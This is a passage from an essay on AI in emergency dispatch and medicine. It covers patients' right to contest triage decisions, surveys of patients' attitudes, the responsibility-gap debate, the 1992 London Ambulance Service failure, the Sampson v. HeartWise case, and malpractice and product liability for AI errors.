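This requires much less than a model simple enough for a person to work through every calculation, so Ploug and Holm say it doesn't reduce accuracy, though staff would need time and training to answer questions. They would also hold doctors to an equivalent standard, since nobody can fully reconstruct a doctor's reasoning either. The hardest item to supply is probably the list of inputs that mattered most. With some models, a small, seemingly unrelated change in the data can produce a very different list, so a patient might contest a reason that had little to do with the result.

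Most of the list can wait until after an emergency, because it describes the system or what is already in the patient's record. Changes that would alter the decision are worth mentioning at once, because doing so takes a few seconds and could save the patient's life. A dispatcher could tell the woman in Seattle, "Your father can wait because he has no chest pain and is breathing normally. Call back if either changes."

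### Having a person look again

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) warns that "consent is not contestability". A patient who agreed to the use of AI may still have good reason to dispute its recommendation. Whoever reviews the dispute needs the same information and authority as any other supervisor, because a reviewer who sees only the transcript and score that led to the mistake may well repeat it.

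A caller waiting for an ambulance needs a review within minutes. According to her estate's lawsuit, Pamela Hogan called back several times during her ten-hour wait. A service could automatically pass every repeat call to a dispatcher who reassesses the patient before seeing any score. This would also be fairer than reviewing only the cases of people who demand it. Moving one caller up the queue moves another down, so reviews on demand would favor confident callers who speak the dispatcher's language at the expense of others.

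European law partly supports these claims. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where such decisions are allowed, the person affected can generally obtain human intervention and contest the result. An advisory system may fall outside this rule if a dispatcher really makes the decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds no explicit right for patients to avoid automated medical decisions in either EU or Council of Europe law.

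Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency dispatch and patient triage, but not to diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. It doesn't create an appeal fast enough for someone who needs an ambulance.

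### What patients say they accept

Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed patients with MRI appointments at a German university hospital between December 2022 and October 2023. The final questionnaire, which 161 patients completed, asked them to tick boxes under "I am in favour of the use of artificial intelligence in the following areas" and to say when they wanted to be informed.

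| Use of AI | In favour | Want to be informed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| Support during procedures | 64.7% | 64.1% |
| Treatment decisions | 54.5% | 75.0% |
| Deciding the order of patients | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| Selecting patients | 17.3% | 46.2% |

Baldus and colleagues conclude that patients reject AI in triage. That may be too strong, since someone who left a box empty might have been unsure rather than opposed. The researchers suggest that triage frightens people and that many don't understand how it works even without AI. Patients who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to favour using it for triage.

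A small British study also found reluctance to use a chatbot for triage. Misro, in *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, asked 74 adults whether they would use a chatbot or a nurse for triage at their nearest emergency department. About 80% were comfortable with the nurse, and 20% were ready to use the chatbot. Misro works for a medical AI company. The study excluded 28 people with poor digital skills, who would probably have been even less willing to use the chatbot.

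In the largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries in 2023. Of those who answered the question about who should make a diagnosis, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to work together, with physicians making the final decision. Only 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone, and 6.6% wanted physicians to do so.

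Busch and colleagues also offered a choice between "a high degree of accuracy" with a comprehensible decision path and "a higher accuracy" without one. Respondents preferred the comprehensible system, 70.2% to 29.8%. But the options didn't specify how much accuracy patients would give up, and some respondents might have chosen differently if told that 50 more people in every 1,000 would go undiagnosed.

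According to *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), experiments have also found that patients accept AI-based care more readily when physicians endorse and explain it, and react badly when nobody discloses it. Most participants in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) also wanted to be able to opt out. These surveys are good evidence that patients want to be told when AI is used, but weaker evidence about dispatch, because in most of them people in hospitals answered questions about their own care that didn't mention the other patients who would wait.

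### When nothing can be given beforehand

An unconscious patient can't be told, asked or given reasons before the ambulance leaves. The service can still explain what happened afterwards if it kept a record. For each case, it would need to save the information the software received, the score, the threshold, the software version, and what the dispatcher saw and did. If the software ranked patients, the service would also need to record who else was waiting and how many ambulances were free. Without this record, neither the patient nor an investigator could tell whether a delay came from the software, the dispatcher or a shortage of vehicles. Keeping such records puts patients' privacy at risk, so a service would have to limit who can see them and for how long.

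The service should also tell patients about errors without waiting for a complaint, because many of those harmed have no reason to suspect one. Software makes it easier to find these people. Once the service learns of a fault, it can run the corrected version on its saved cases and see whose priority changes. Such a check would be useful for faults like the untested software change in Britain's liver scheme. It will miss some errors, since a mistranscribed call may look normal in the record unless someone listens to it again.

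Some harm will occur even when the software works as intended. If a service sends an urgent ambulance only when the risk of cardiac arrest is at least 3.4%, up to one in 30 of the callers just below that level will be in cardiac arrest. The service should tell a family who lost someone this way that it chose this threshold, and why, rather than blame a malfunction or call the death unavoidable.

After the emergency, an appeal can still correct the patient's record, lead to an apology or support a claim for compensation. Relatives should also be able to appeal, since the patient may have died or be too ill to do so. If the software misapplied the rule, the service can investigate and fix the fault. If the family objects to the rule itself, the appeal should go to the health authority that chose it, because a dispatch manager can't change it. The authority may keep the rule, but it should have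 to give the family its reasons.

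## Who is morally responsible for an error?

Suppose a man phones an emergency line about what he thinks is bad indigestion. The service's software rates the call as low priority, because few past callers who mentioned indigestion were in danger. No dispatcher reviews the rating. The man is having a heart attack, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. Even if the service explains to his family how this happened, they may still ask who is responsible for his death.

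When bereaved relatives ask who is responsible for a fatal error, they may be asking who deserves blame for doing something wrong, who owes them an explanation, or who has a duty to repair the harm by compensating them and preventing similar deaths. Someone can owe an explanation or compensation without deserving blame. If a child kicks a ball through a neighbour's window, the parents may have done nothing wrong, but they still owe the neighbour an explanation and a new window.

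Blame has the strictest conditions. Matthias (2004) holds in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between alternatives. Who deserves blame for the man's death therefore depends on what each party could control and could have known.

### Who could have prevented the death?

The developer chose the records the software learned from, decided what it should predict, and tested it. Its staff couldn't have known about this caller, but they could have checked how often the software missed heart attacks that callers described as indigestion. If they didn't check, they may deserve blame. If they found the weakness and told the service, the service takes on more of the responsibility. Sparrow (2007) makes the same point about weapons in *Killer Robots*. If manufacturers disclose that a weapon may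 attack the wrong target, the people who decide to use it anyway accept that risk.

Matthias thinks an operating manual transfers control in a similar way, because the owner learns from it what to expect from the product. Someone who burns down their house during normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

The service had the most control. It chose to let software rate calls without review, and it could have kept a dispatcher on any call that mentioned pain in the chest or stomach. It could also have run the software in the background on its own calls for a few months before relying on it. But a small service may have nobody who can run such a test, and it can't easily learn about weaknesses that the developer keeps secret.

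The regulator decided what evidence the developer needed before selling the software. It knew less about local callers than the service did, but it may have been the only body to receive reports from every service using the product. Five deaths from missed heart attacks in five towns suggest a fault, even though each service might see its own case as bad luck. A regulator that had such reports and did nothing would share the blame.

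The dispatcher on duty never saw the call, so she had no control over the rating and no way of knowing it was wrong. She might deserve some blame if she had noticed similar mistakes before and told nobody.

In practice, at least one of these parties will often have been careless. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer tested the software thoroughly, the service and the regulator checked the results, and the man still died.

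### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, some argue, nobody can fairly be blamed because no person had enough control or knowledge. Applied to the man's death, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known the relevant facts.
2. The developer could not predict or control how the software would rate this call, because the software learned from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.
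3. The service and the regulator could not predict or control the rating either, and the dispatcher never saw it.
4. Software cannot deserve blame.
5. Nobody else had more control or knowledge than these parties.
6. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the man's death.

Matthias provides most of the support for step 2. Programmers once wrote every instruction in a program, so they could find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it and see what it does. Software that keeps learning while in use is even less predictable, because it improves by trial and error, which requires making some mistakes.

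One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If a healthy patient is then diagnosed with cancer, he thinks the programmer can't justly be blamed. Having an expert check every result would solve the problem, but the system is designed for places with no experienced pathologist.

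Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejects each option. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand enough to be fully responsible for what they do.

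Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to use fully autonomous weapons, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody can be held responsible for killing them. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible.

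Sparrow's conclusion about autonomous weapons is hard to apply to ambulances because triage software, unlike a weapon, is meant to save people, and it may save more of them than dispatchers would. A service that rejected safer software because nobody would be to blame for its errors would let more people die so that someone could be blamed for their deaths, even though medicine already accepts that some patients die through nobody's fault.

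### Replies to the argument

One reply is that steps 2 and 3 are wrong. The developer and the service couldn't have known that this man would die, but they could have known how often the software would make such mistakes. If it misses 1% of heart attacks and the service gets 2,000 heart attack calls a year, it will miss about 20 of them. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because a statistic can't rule out an error in a particular case. But people often deserve blame for taking risks with strangers, as a driver does for speeding past a school, even without knowing which child, if any, the car will hit.

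The service then deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. If dispatchers would have missed only ten heart attacks a year, the service made things worse and should have known it. If they would have missed 40, and nobody could have reduced the software's 20 misses without causing more harm elsewhere, the service did nothing wrong. In that case nobody is to blame and nobody should be, just as when a patient dies from a rare reaction to a drug that a doctor was right to prescribe.

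This reply works well for software that doesn't change after testing. If the software keeps learning, last year's error rate may no longer be accurate. Even then, somebody chose to let it keep learning and could have tested it again.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. This objection can be developed by asking how a machine can be independent enough to free its makers from responsibility, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. If it doesn't really make decisions, its behaviour results from the decisions of the people who built and used it. The example of child soldiers suggests that something can be in between, but software that turns a call into a priority score is much simpler than a child. Sparrow himself compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell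 will land in the wrong place. By that standard, the service accepted the risk of error when it switched the software on.

Other philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame, but point out that blame is only one kind of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the person it affected, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who feels responsible for preventing the harm. These gaps have different causes and remedies. Good records would help the service explain the man's rating to his family, even if nobody deserved blame for it. On this view, step 6 may be true, but it shows much less than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests.

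Another reply is that the argument treats each party separately and leaves out what they could have done together. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by placing responsibility within the military chain of command, where people at many levels already share it.

*When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) shows how many people contribute to a single medical result, using the example of software that looks for malformations in brain scans. A missed diagnosis could result from a fault in the scanner, the image-cleaning program, the reference atlas of an average brain or the classification software. It could also result from researchers choosing the wrong things to measure or from a mistake by the doctor. If the software is a neural network, the people who chose its settings or supplied its training data could also have caused the error.

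Sharing responsibility needn't make each person's share small. Suppose that either the developer or the service could have saved the man by testing the software on calls about indigestion. Each failed to do something that would have prevented his death, and neither failure excuses the other. But if everyone is responsible, each party may assume that another will act. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (Kim, 2025) describes a proposal for collective accountability, intended to prevent this by having everyone who develops or deploys a system share responsibility for it. That would work only if each of them knew which checks they had to make.

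### Could the software itself be to blame?

Some philosophers reject step 4, though it may seem obvious. Verdicchio and Perin discuss Floridi and Sanders, who argue that artificial agents can be moral agents without having minds. They also discuss Mulligan, who thinks a robot can be as blameworthy as a person if free will only means doing what one intends without being forced by anything external.

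Verdicchio and Perin argue that moral agency requires both a normal capacity to deliberate and an awareness of one's decisions as one's own. In their view, AI systems lack this awareness. Verdicchio and Perin can't excuse software on the grounds that it only does what its training makes it do, because they think that factors beyond our control shape human choices too, and that we are responsible anyway. They add that blame has a social purpose, which is to tell the wrongdoer and everyone else that the act was wrong. Blaming software couldn't serve this purpose, because nobody would see the man's death as the software's own act.

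That last claim may be too strong, since Mulligan thinks people have an instinct to blame robots. But people also get angry at printers, and that doesn't show that printers deserve blame. Whether AI in general can be aware is harder to settle, because we can't observe awareness directly. The software in this case, though, only turns calls into scores, and nothing suggests that it is aware of doing so.

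Sparrow sets a similarly demanding test, under which a machine can be responsible only if we can punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer. We would also have to feel that we owed it something if we punished it and then learned that it was innocent. Sparrow notes that using such machines as soldiers would defeat the purpose of replacing human soldiers, because the machines' deaths would matter as much. Likewise, if dispatch software could suffer, we would have to worry about how the emergency service treated it.

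The service can still suspend the software, correct it or stop using it. Verdicchio and Perin regard these steps as prevention rather than punishment. The software could generate an apology, but it would lose nothing by apologising and might make the same mistake on the next call. Blaming the software could also do harm by drawing attention away from the people who built it and chose to rely on it.

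### London's failed dispatch system

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service, which covered about 6.8 million people, switched to a computer system meant to choose ambulances automatically for most calls. Within hours the system was losing track of its vehicles. It sent several ambulances to some incidents and failed to send the closest one to others. People who were still waiting called again, and at the worst point on the first day callers waited about ten minutes on average for someone to answer. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

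South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found many contributors.

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Senior managers | Set a deadline of 11 months from advertising for suppliers, though consultants had recommended 19 months even for a ready-made system and most bidders had raised concerns |
| Purchasing team | Recommended a bid about £700,000 below the next cheapest without finding out why it was so low, and didn't show the board references that raised doubts about the supplier |
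| Ambulance board | Accepted managers' assurances and never ordered a full independent review |
| Regional health authority | Had purchasing rules that favoured the lowest price and gave little guidance on judging quality |
| Software supplier | Took on a project far larger than any it had handled before, and often delivered software late |

The service went ahead with 81 known problems unsolved, including two that it had itself rated as severe. In earlier months, the main safeguard had been that staff kept paper records and could override the computer's choices. On 26 October managers took away the paper, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. Staff then found it much harder to notice and correct the computer's mistakes about where vehicles were, and each error made others more likely.

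The inquiry team concluded that the computer had mostly worked as designed on those first two days, but that the design was badly flawed. It relied on nearly perfect information about every vehicle, which London's overloaded radio network couldn't provide. A minor programming error did crash the system on 4 November, and the backup failed to take over because nobody had tested it properly.

Many accounts of the failure give a death toll. *Safety failure*, a discussion of computing in medicine, reports the widely held belief that about 20 people died as a result. But the inquiry team wrote that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, and asked media outlets that had reported such deaths to make this clear. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, which may have encouraged the belief, though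 giving evidence about a death doesn't mean the service caused it. The delays may still have harmed patients, since it can be hard for a coroner to tell whether someone would have lived if help had come sooner.

Hansard (1993) records the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, telling Parliament that there had been "a series of failures on all sides". The London collapse is therefore poor evidence for a responsibility gap. No single person caused it, but several people ignored warnings or failed to ask obvious questions. The software also followed rules that programmers had written, so nobody could blame unpredictable learning. When a learning system fails, investigators should look for the same ordinary mistakes before concluding that nobody could have known.

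### When the nearest person gets the blame

London's managers repeatedly blamed ambulance crews for deliberately misusing the new system. Crews were supposed to press buttons to report their progress on each job, and the computer lost track of them if they didn't. The inquiry team found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse and thought it was at most one of many causes. Missing reports also had innocent explanations. Some crews were busy with difficult incidents, some were in places without radio coverage, and some had given up after the equipment repeatedly failed to send their reports.

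People in the crews' position are sometimes called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. They take the blame for a system they barely control, which protects its designers. A related term, "liability sink", describes clinicians who bear the legal consequences of software errors they had little chance of preventing. The worry here is that the wrong person gets the blame, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap, where nobody does.

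The service could easily put the dispatcher in this position. Suppose it had required her to approve every rating, but gave her so many that she had only a few seconds for each. She approves the man's low rating, and he dies. The record now shows that a person made the decision, although she had little more control than when she never saw the call. Automation bias would make her even less likely to notice the mistake.

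Sparrow saw the same danger for military officers. Holding the commanding officer responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does would ensure that somebody answers for each death, but it could punish officers for decisions they didn't control. He also doubted that giving a person the final say would solve the problem. A fighter pilot who decides whether to fire may have to rely on a computer to tell friend from enemy. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear whether we can blame the pilot.

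Verdicchio and Perin try to avoid blaming doctors either too much or too little. Under their "principle of confidence", a doctor may rely on a tool that others have properly tested, without checking it constantly, unless there are clear signs of a problem. A doctor who ignored such signs, or used the tool for an unapproved purpose, could be responsible for the resulting harm. Members of a surgical team already rely on one another in this way.

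They admit that the principle has a weakness, because a doctor may have to check the result to notice anything wrong with it. They suggest that doctors reach a diagnosis independently when nobody can follow the software's reasoning. That may be possible with a scan, but a dispatcher who had to assess every caller from scratch would save little time by using the software.

A fairer test for the dispatcher is what other competent dispatchers would have done with the same screen, workload and training. If most of them would also have approved the rating, the blame belongs with whoever set up the work. But if she heard the man struggling to breathe and approved the rating because her shift was about to end, she deserves blame herself, however badly the service designed the system.

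### Answering and repairing without blame

Blame for a death depends on what people did and knew, so nobody can decide beforehand who deserves it. But a service can decide in advance who will explain a death and who will put things right, because those duties can be part of a job. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that responsibility is harder to assign in complex systems. If nobody is assigned to give that account, each organisation can refer the family to another.

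The duties in the man's case could be divided like this:

| Who | What they should explain | How they should help repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it tested the software, which weaknesses it knew about, and which details of the call affected the rating | Correct the fault and warn every service that uses the software |
| Ambulance service | Why it let the software act alone, and whether an ambulance was free | Apologise, support the family and look for other patients with the same problem |
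| Regulator | What evidence it accepted, and which earlier reports it had received | Restrict or withdraw approval if necessary, and alert other services |
| Dispatcher | What she saw and did, if she was involved | Report similar mistakes |

These duties apply even if no one has done anything wrong, and some apply before any harm occurs. Duffourc and Giovanniello (2024) conclude in *The Autonomous AI Physician* that everyone involved in developing and using such a system is obliged to ensure that it is introduced safely and responsibly.

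Jim Harris, the chairman of the London Ambulance Board, resigned after the inquiry. In an interview described in Learning on Screen's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he accepted responsibility for the board's failure to deliver, but argued that its members had acted properly by questioning managers, who had assured them that the system was ready. This is coherent, because someone can answer for an organisation's failure without admitting personal fault. But the inquiry team found that the board had neither received nor asked for enough information to do its job, so he may not have been free of blame.

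The London board's lines of accountability had looked sound on paper. The inquiry team recommended that the authority and the board's members agree their precise responsibilities in writing, and that the board receive regular reports. For triage software, the person who answers for errors would need access to the records of each call and the authority to switch the software off. Without these, a manager would only replace the dispatcher as the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

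Money for repair can also be arranged in advance. Kim describes a proposal to charge the parties involved in medical AI a fee for a compensation fund, separate from their direct liability. The man's family could then get help without first proving who was at fault, which might take years when so many people contributed. But if every company paid the same fee, the fund would give careless ones no reason to improve. Higher fees for products with more serious errors would help, if companies couldn't lower their fees by leaving errors unreported.

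Compensation and an explanation can't replace blame when someone deserves it. If the developer knew that its software missed heart attacks described as indigestion and hid this to make a sale, the family could reasonably feel that a payment from a fund was not enough and want the people who hid it to admit it. Other services would also need to know before trusting that company again.

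## Who is legally liable for an error?

Suppose the family of the man whose heart attack was mistaken for indigestion goes to court. They don't have to show that anyone deserves moral blame, but they do have to fit his death into a legal category. If they claim that the people caring for him were careless, the category is malpractice liability, a clinician's or hospital's duty to compensate for care below the professional standard. If they claim that the software was faulty, the category is product liability, a manufacturer's duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product.

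### What a claimant has to prove

Malpractice is a form of negligence. The family must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent professional, and caused harm by doing so. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts set the standard. Since *Bolam* (1957), a doctor has not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a doctor can be negligent even if the whole profession follows the same practice.

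Ambulance services can also be liable for negligence. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held London's ambulance service liable for an unexplained delay in reaching a woman with severe asthma. The judges suggested that the outcome might be different if a shortage of ambulances or conflicting priorities had caused the delay, so a family whose relative was ranked behind another caller could find it harder to win. Many American states also limit claims against public emergency services.

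Courts consider how likely and serious a harm was and how hard it would have been to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *PL*

Berz treats the formula as an aid to thinking rather than a test in English law. Suppose a dispatcher's review of a low-rated call about indigestion costs $5. The software makes a dangerous mistake in one such call in 2,000, a review would catch half of these mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs $1 million. A review then prevents an average loss of $250, so skipping it looks careless. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in only one such call in 200,000, a review prevents an average loss of $2.50, and skipping it looks reasonable. The family can't tell which is true without data that only the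 service and the developer are likely to have.

Product liability usually doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the family must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. American law counts manufacturing flaws, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings as defects. In many states, someone who claims that a design was unsafe must show that a safer one was feasible. American courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is a product.

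| | Malpractice | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual defendant | Doctor, hospital or ambulance service | Manufacturer or seller |
| What went wrong | Care fell below the professional standard | The product was defective |
| Must someone have been careless? | Yes | Usually not |
| Main difficulty with autonomous software | No professional assessed the patient | A wrong answer doesn't prove a defect |

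Both kinds of claim also require proof of causation, normally on the balance of probabilities, which means that the error more likely than not caused the harm. This rule can leave people who were harmed by an error without compensation. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with some emergency survive if help comes promptly, and only 10 survive if it comes late. A software fault delays help for 100 of them, and 90 die, including 20 who would have lived with prompt help. Each family can show only a 22% chance that the delay killed their relative, so all 90 claims fail.

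The same rule can also compensate too many people. If 70 of 100 patients would survive with prompt help and 20 with late help, the delay causes 50 of the 80 deaths. Each family can show a 62.5% chance that the delay caused the death, so all 80 could win, including 30 whose relatives would have died anyway. Courts could instead award each family compensation in proportion to the probability. In the first example, 90 families would each receive 22% of full compensation, and the total would equal full compensation for the 20 avoidable deaths. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival in roughly this way, but English courts have refused to do so in medical cases.

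### Why autonomous software fits neither category

Malpractice law compares what a professional did with what a competent colleague would have done. No professional assessed the man's call, so there is no decision to compare. His family could argue that the service was negligent in buying the software or letting it act alone, but there is much less agreement about how a competent service tests triage software than about how a competent nurse questions a caller.

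Product liability seems a better fit for software that acts alone, but even good software makes mistakes. If no feasible design would miss fewer heart attacks, the man may have died even though the product had no defect. To prove a defect, the family would probably need experts who could examine the model, its training data and its results in similar cases. Hiring them can cost more than the claim is worth.

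Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. Berz doubts that this inference will often help patients harmed by AI. False negatives occur even in properly tested systems, and several organisations usually share control of the software. An error also doesn't show whether the cause was the model, the information it received or how the service used it.

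A manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn about a medical product by warning the doctor, whom American courts call a "learned intermediary". If the product is software that advises the doctor, the manufacturer can argue that the doctor made the decision, while the doctor argues that nobody could have spotted the software's mistake. The manufacturer's defence should be much weaker for an autonomous system, because no doctor decides whether to act on its output.

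### A death after heart screening in Alabama

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had recently died of an inherited heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had it too. The clinic offered a screening programme of up to 31 tests developed by a Texas company, HeartWise. The state's Supreme Court described what happened next in its 2023 judgment, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (published on Justia).

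Clinic staff tested Sampson and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared each result with fixed criteria and produced a report that listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors said that he didn't believe HeartWise had received the ultrasound images, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. Sampson's mother said a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had "a clean bill of health". He collapsed 17 days later and died of an inherited heart muscle disease.

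His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. A lower court dismissed all her claims without a trial, but the Supreme Court restored some of them.

| Claim | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissal upheld |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Claim restored |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Claim restored |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissal upheld |

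The court didn't treat HeartWise's licence as a complete defence, although Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because the licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence gave the clinic the final say over patient care, and the court used it to decide which tasks were HeartWise's responsibility. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate criteria in its software, and the judges accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient.

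The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because Alicia Sampson's complaint was about the interpretation of the tests, the diagnosis and the failure to refer her husband to a heart specialist, which were the doctors' responsibilities. She later argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but her complaint didn't include that accusation and her experts didn't support it. One of them, a heart specialist, testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old.

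The negligence Sampson alleged was poor medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs. But FindLaw's *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* explains that both sides agreed HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under that statute, so the court held that it couldn't be at fault for those errors. A developer whose software itself made the diagnosis could be in a similar position, unless the claimant argued that the product was badly designed.

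HeartWise still had to face the fraud claim. It had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website before booking. The majority thought a jury could find that Sampson had relied on the company's claims. One justice disagreed because Sampson had answered "Sister" to a question on the clinic's form about how he had heard of it. The court didn't decide whether HeartWise's claims were false or had caused his death, because the company had not raised those points in the lower court.

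The claim against the doctors returned on procedural grounds, because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that they were negligent. It is also weak evidence of how courts will treat modern AI, because the software applied fixed criteria and didn't learn from data. The case does show that the wording of a complaint matters a great deal, and that advertising can expose a developer to a claim that its licence doesn't prevent.

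### Is it safer for doctors to follow the software?

A doctor could be sued for following an AI's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice. Froomkin and his co-authors, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require doctors to use machines once the machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis. Berz thinks better average results are not enough, and that a doctor has a duty to follow software only if its use is lawful, an authoritative body has endorsed it for that purpose, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer.

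The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes clinical guidance for England. If NICE recommended a tool and explained its limits, a doctor who didn't use it would have to give a good reason, such as that the patient differed from those the developer tested it on, or had refused it. General unease about AI wouldn't be enough. A doctor who followed an endorsed tool would usually be acting reasonably, unless its output contradicted clear symptoms or the doctor was using the tool outside its intended purpose.

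Berz argues that average performance is not enough to judge a particular case. Software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one using it, and it may do worse for patients with rare conditions. These are good reasons to overrule the software if the doctor has relevant evidence, but weaker ones if not, because the average is then the best available guide to that patient too. Berz's demand for an understandable answer is also hard to reconcile with the finding that explanations don't reliably help clinicians detect mistakes. It might be better to make a duty to follow the software depend on evidence of when it fails.

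Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of the case, in which an AI had recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave the doctor no comparable protection.

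In another experiment, by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan if AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors the AI's error rates could reduce this effect. Mock jurors read short summaries and don't deliberate for days as real juries may, so the experiments are better evidence of how AI advice changes people's judgements than of how often doctors will lose in court.

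If doctors expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to agree with the software even when they doubt it. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is only a 2% chance that a spot flagged by the software is harmful. Ordering another scan protects the radiologist from a lawsuit, while the patient bears the worry and radiation. The legal risk makes the radiologist more likely to order further tests, even though no one has decided that this is good for patients.

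The way a hospital organises its doctors' work can also turn them into "liability sinks". In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a hospital that asks doctors only to check the software's results and gives each doctor more patients because checking is quick. They warn that when courts hold several parties liable for an error, a doctor's share of the liability may exceed their real influence on the decision.

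### When the evidence is missing

Patients can rarely investigate these errors without records that belong to the defendant. English courts can sometimes hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. Berz discusses a case in which an employer, the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company, had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. The court judged the claimant's evidence more generously and treated the company's arguments with scepticism.

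Courts don't draw adverse conclusions every time a record is missing. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the claimant wanted the court to draw one from the defendant's failure to produce a call log. The court refused because the defendant had no duty to preserve the log. Berz thinks judges could draw adverse conclusions when a hospital uses opaque software and fails to keep its outputs, especially if regulations required the hospital to keep them.

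Once the relevant rules of the EU's AI Act apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a lawsuit. Alicia Sampson filed hers almost two years after her husband's death. If a family waited that long under the EU rule, an ambulance service that had met the minimum might have no logs left to examine. A better rule would require services to keep the logs until the time limit for a claim had passed.

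### The dispute over who should pay in the United States

In the 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work. Respondents ranked clear rules on liability highest among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in it. On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on the subject.

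According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' performance and limitations. A hospital, insurer or other organisation that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who choose not to use a tool or decline to follow its advice.

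The case for this policy is that doctors can't inspect or correct a model. In the AMA's example, software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check it. The juror experiments also suggest that doctors face pressure to agree with the software, which protecting those who reject its advice would reduce.

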